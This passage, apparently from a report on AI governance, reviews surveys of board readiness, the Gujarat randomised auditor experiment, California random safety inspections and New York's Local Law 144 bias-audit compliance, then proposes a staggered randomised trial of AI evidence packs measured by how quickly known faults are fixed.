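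Several surveys from 2026 had similar results, but they used different questions and so don't update either figure. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) surveyed 772 directors and senior executives worldwide and found that most boards don't have AI on the agenda of every meeting. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of listed US companies and concludes that boards are still developing the skills and information flows they need to oversee AI. It also found that 81 per cent of directors considered fit with the board's culture very important in a new board member, compared with 27 per cent for specialist knowledge of subjects such as AI. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and reports that controls are lagging behind the spread of autonomous systems.

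EY, McKinsey, Protiviti and PwC sell governance advice, and NACD sells memberships and events to directors, so a finding that boards are unprepared helps their business. The results may still be right, but readers should look up the survey question before repeating the number. A more useful survey would collect the last AI report each board received and check whether it contained a threshold, an overdue repair and a request for a decision.

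### How engineers manage safety evidence

Less is known about the people who assemble the evidence. *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards* (Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 industries who work on safety-critical computer systems. They most often used test and verification results, requirements and design specifications as evidence. They mostly checked by hand whether the evidence was complete and which parts of it a change had affected, and they often relied on checklists and expert judgement to assess it. They presented their arguments as text more often than as diagrams, and had adopted few of the techniques that researchers had worked on most.

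Checking by hand is harder for AI systems because they change so often. The survey is small, more than ten years old and not about AI, so it can't show how AI teams work today. But the engineers surveyed had left many earlier research tools unused, which is a reason for caution about the prototypes that collect evidence automatically.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most industries. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

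Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
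2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

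Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two systems, and its figures for the new one are derived from the paper's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
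| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of factories had soot and dust levels just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. An executive who sees many results narrowly pass should ask for some of the tests to be repeated.

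Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories where the central fund paid it, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Auditors who misreport to please a client may therefore report honestly under different terms. Tentative evidence suggests that fear of rechecks also helped. After engineers rechecked a factory that a firm had audited, the firm reported more accurately at other factories under the old system.

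### Did honest audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be tiny or substantial. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they had good reason to believe those readings were genuine.

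Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution and the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the limit were too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was above the limit but less than one and a half times it.

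The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison is over time, not between randomly chosen groups. Duflo and colleagues expect some parts to be useless alone. For example, higher pay without rechecks would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

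In 2015 the regulator extended the random assignment of auditors statewide, using software so that officials can't influence who audits whom, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. The reform also includes fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, which supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors could eventually learn to collude with the people who recheck them, so measuring accuracy again under the permanent system would be valuable.

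### Random inspections in California

Government inspectors can also reduce harm directly, without relying on an auditor. California's workplace safety regulator used to choose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival.

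The cost of injuries fell by more than their number, which suggests that inspected employers did not merely become better at hiding injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so hiding would have reduced the number by more than the cost.

This study is valuable because it measures harm to people. But the inspectors visited the workplaces and could order changes and impose fines, so the result supports sending someone to test the refund agent much more than sending someone to read about it.

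### New York's missing bias audits

New York City requires bias audits of some AI tools used in hiring and promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for these decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13, both under 5 per cent. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. The paper calls the result "null compliance"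 because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

Official enforcement also appears to have missed cases of non-compliance. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

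The law's main weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and nobody publishes a list of those that say it doesn't. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such a tool. A regulator could then check the statements and punish false ones. Similarly, if each team in a company decides whether its system is risky enough to need an evidence pack, the board should receive a list of the systems without one, with the reasons.

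### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result is most relevant to who chooses and pays the auditor. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its own auditor. Lawmakers who require audits of AI developers, as Illinois will from 2028, could instead have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. But random assignment requires enough competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the experiment, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model. An AI auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year.

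A deployer can copy the rechecks more easily. At the retailer, internal audit could choose the tester, pay for the work from its own budget and have someone else repeat a random fifth of the tests. If a tester invented ten results, the chance that none of them would be rechecked is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the tenth power).

Rechecks work only for claims that a second person can measure in the same way. For example, two engineers can send the same 1,000 split refunds to the same version of the payment system and compare the counts. Even independent engineers can't do this with a developer's judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low".

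Even if audits of AI become more honest, the systems may not change unless someone penalises bad results. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because they faced closure. In the Belfer Center's study of AI evaluations, companies publicly answered only 14 per cent of the significant findings.

### A trial a company could run

None of these studies randomised evidence packs or executive reports for AI. A large company could do so at moderate cost. Suppose the retailer belongs to a group with 24 business units, each with its own AI systems and executives. The group plans to introduce packs and quarterly reports in every unit but can't do it all at once, so it draws lots to decide the order.

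| Quarter | Units with packs and reports | Units without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 |

Every unit eventually gets the new system, which makes managers more likely to agree. Comparing units within the same quarter keeps a busy Christmas or a new model from being mistaken for an effect of the packs.

The outcome is how quickly units fix known faults. In the first week of each quarter, testers from outside the units give every unit a list of ten faults, such as a chatbot that misstates customers' right to return goods. The testers must search in the same way everywhere. If the group counted the faults that units found themselves, packs might reveal many small, easy ones and make repairs seem faster. A fault counts as fixed only when someone who doesn't know which units have packs retests the system and confirms the repair. Because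 some faults will never be fixed and so have no repair time, the main figure should be the share fixed within 30 days.

In every unit, any fault that could seriously hurt a customer should go straight to senior management and stay out of the comparison. The group should write down what counts as serious before the draw.

The trial would cover 1,200 faults. Suppose units without packs fix 40 per cent of faults within 30 days, and lasting differences between units account for a tenth of the variation in results. By a standard formula for staggered trials, the trial would have nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 55 per cent, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent. Finding no improvement would therefore be stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Executives who read about slow repairs in one unit might press the others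 to speed up, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

As in Gujarat, the group would be testing several measures together. To separate the effects of the pack and the report, it could give some units only the pack, but 24 units are too few to measure both well, so several companies would have to pool their results.

Faster repairs would not prove that customers suffer less harm. The California study needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4 per cent fall in injuries, and severe AI incidents are probably much rarer than injuries in hazardous industries. Repair time is more practical to measure because every unit completes enough repairs within a year. The group should publish its plan before the first quarter and commit to publishing the result, since a company that sells or has paid for such a system will be tempted to withhold an unfavourable one.
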